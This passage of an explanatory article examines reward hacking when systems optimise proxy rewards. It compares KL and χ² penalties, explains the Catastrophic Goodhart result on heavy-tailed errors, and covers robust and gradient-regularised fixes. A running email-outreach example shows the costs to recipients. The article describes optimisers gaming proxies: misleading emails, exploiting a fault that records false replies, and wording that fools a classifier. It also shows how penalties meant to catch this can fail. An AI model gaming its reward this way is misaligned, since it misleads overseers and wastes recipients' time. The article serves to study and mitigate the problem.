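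Setting the penalty also requires an accurate value of the correlation r. If the service used an estimate of 0.96, the penalty would be only about half as large, and writing only misleading emails would get the highest score.

Developers of language models usually measure the distance from the trusted policy with *KL divergence*, the sum of p × ln(p/q), which penalises very unusual behaviour less heavily than χ² does. They also usually compare only the choices each policy makes in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches a situation. Software that is slightly more likely than the trusted policy to send an email on any given day differs little from it that day, but after three months its recipients may have received far more emails than anyone did before.

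The researchers tested both approaches in simulations. The table shows the true reward, where higher (or less negative) is better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
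| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave very poor results, while adding the χ² penalty beat the trusted policy every time. In the pandemic simulation, however, a system trained on the true reward scored −2.65, so the penalty also prevented most of the possible improvement. The results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a real developer could not measure true reward so easily.

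### When staying close isn't enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward have heavy tails. An optimiser can then earn a very high reward by doing something extreme very rarely.

Suppose some emails trigger a fault that records false replies. The probability that the trusted model writes an email that triggers at least t false replies is 1/t³. For a new model, this probability is 10/t, so it gets an average of at least 10 false replies per email, whatever t is.

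| False replies (t) | Chance under trusted model | Chance under new model | KL divergence | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

As the fault becomes more extreme, KL divergence approaches zero, so the penalty disappears while the false gain remains. χ² grows, however, so the proof doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. The average gain in the proxy cannot exceed σ√χ², so a large false gain requires a large χ² as long as σ is finite. With even heavier tails, σ would be infinite and their guarantee would not apply either.

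The service can rule out failures that depend on extreme reward values by counting at most one reply per person, which bounds the reward. A bound wouldn't stop the failure in version B, which doesn't depend on extreme values. Bounds can also do harm when extreme values are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading program that would ignore huge losses if its reward were bounded.

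The same paper tested two openly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. With light tails, a KL penalty allows large real gains, but the proof also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they probably aren't. Earlier research found that optimising small reward models too hard made language models worse, and the paper suggests that the text with the largest errors also tends to be less useful. The errors in Version B also depend on the true value, because the same trick brings in extra replies and makes them less useful.

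Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee holds without independence, but only if the value of r is right and the new policy never does anything the trusted policy wouldn't. It therefore doesn't cover an optimiser that invents a new kind of trick. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. They train a system to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. This gave better worst-case results across five simulations, but the developer still has to choose r.

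Any such penalty also limits what a system can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore proposes guiding training towards models whose reward changes little when the model changes slightly, on the theory that the proxy is more accurate for such models.

### A better reward is still a proxy

Rewarding useful replies solves the problem with version B, but the software needs a way to identify them. The service could ask each client after their session, but this takes two weeks and the result depends on which clients answer. Or it could train a classifier to recognise replies from people who want coaching. The optimiser might then write "Reply 'Yes, I'm interested' for news of your application", and the classifier would count the replies as useful even if the senders didn't want coaching.

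Even an honest rating after a coaching session doesn't show whether the coaching helped someone find a job. Each improvement to the reward brings it closer to what matters, but usually makes it slower or more expensive to measure. The gain may also be modest. *HGenPush* reports that learning from viewing as well as clicks raised viewing time from notifications at Kuaishou by 0.43%.

### Who bears the cost

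Amazon priced an unsubscribe by what the company lost, so its formula assigned no cost to annoying someone who never unsubscribed. Instagram's model estimated whether people used the app, not whether they were glad they did. At *The Boston Globe*, charging full price to loyal subscribers who would have welcomed a discount was correct by the model's measure.

Version B also takes up recipients' time. The service may never see this, because it notices only the time its own staff spend answering. For every 100,000 emails, B gets 7,650 replies that don't lead to a useful session. If each takes two minutes to write, recipients spend 255 hours on them, compared with 33 hours under A.

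Recipients can't always avoid these harms by opting out. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) tested opt-outs among companies that collect and sell the contact details of possible customers. Emails became less frequent after an opt-out, but also in a control group. The paper attributes most of the drop to this natural decline rather than to companies honoring the requests.

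When the sender and the recipient want different things, somebody has to decide how much each one's interests count. Suppose an email selling an unnecessary course earns the sender £5 on average and leaves each recipient £8 worse off. If the reward counts each pound the recipient loses as 50p, the email scores 5 − 4 = +1 and the software sends it. The software stops sending it only if each of those pounds counts for more than 62.5p. The software can't learn what that weight should be from clicks or replies, however many it collects. The sender usually chooses the weight, or leaves it at zero by measuring only its own results.
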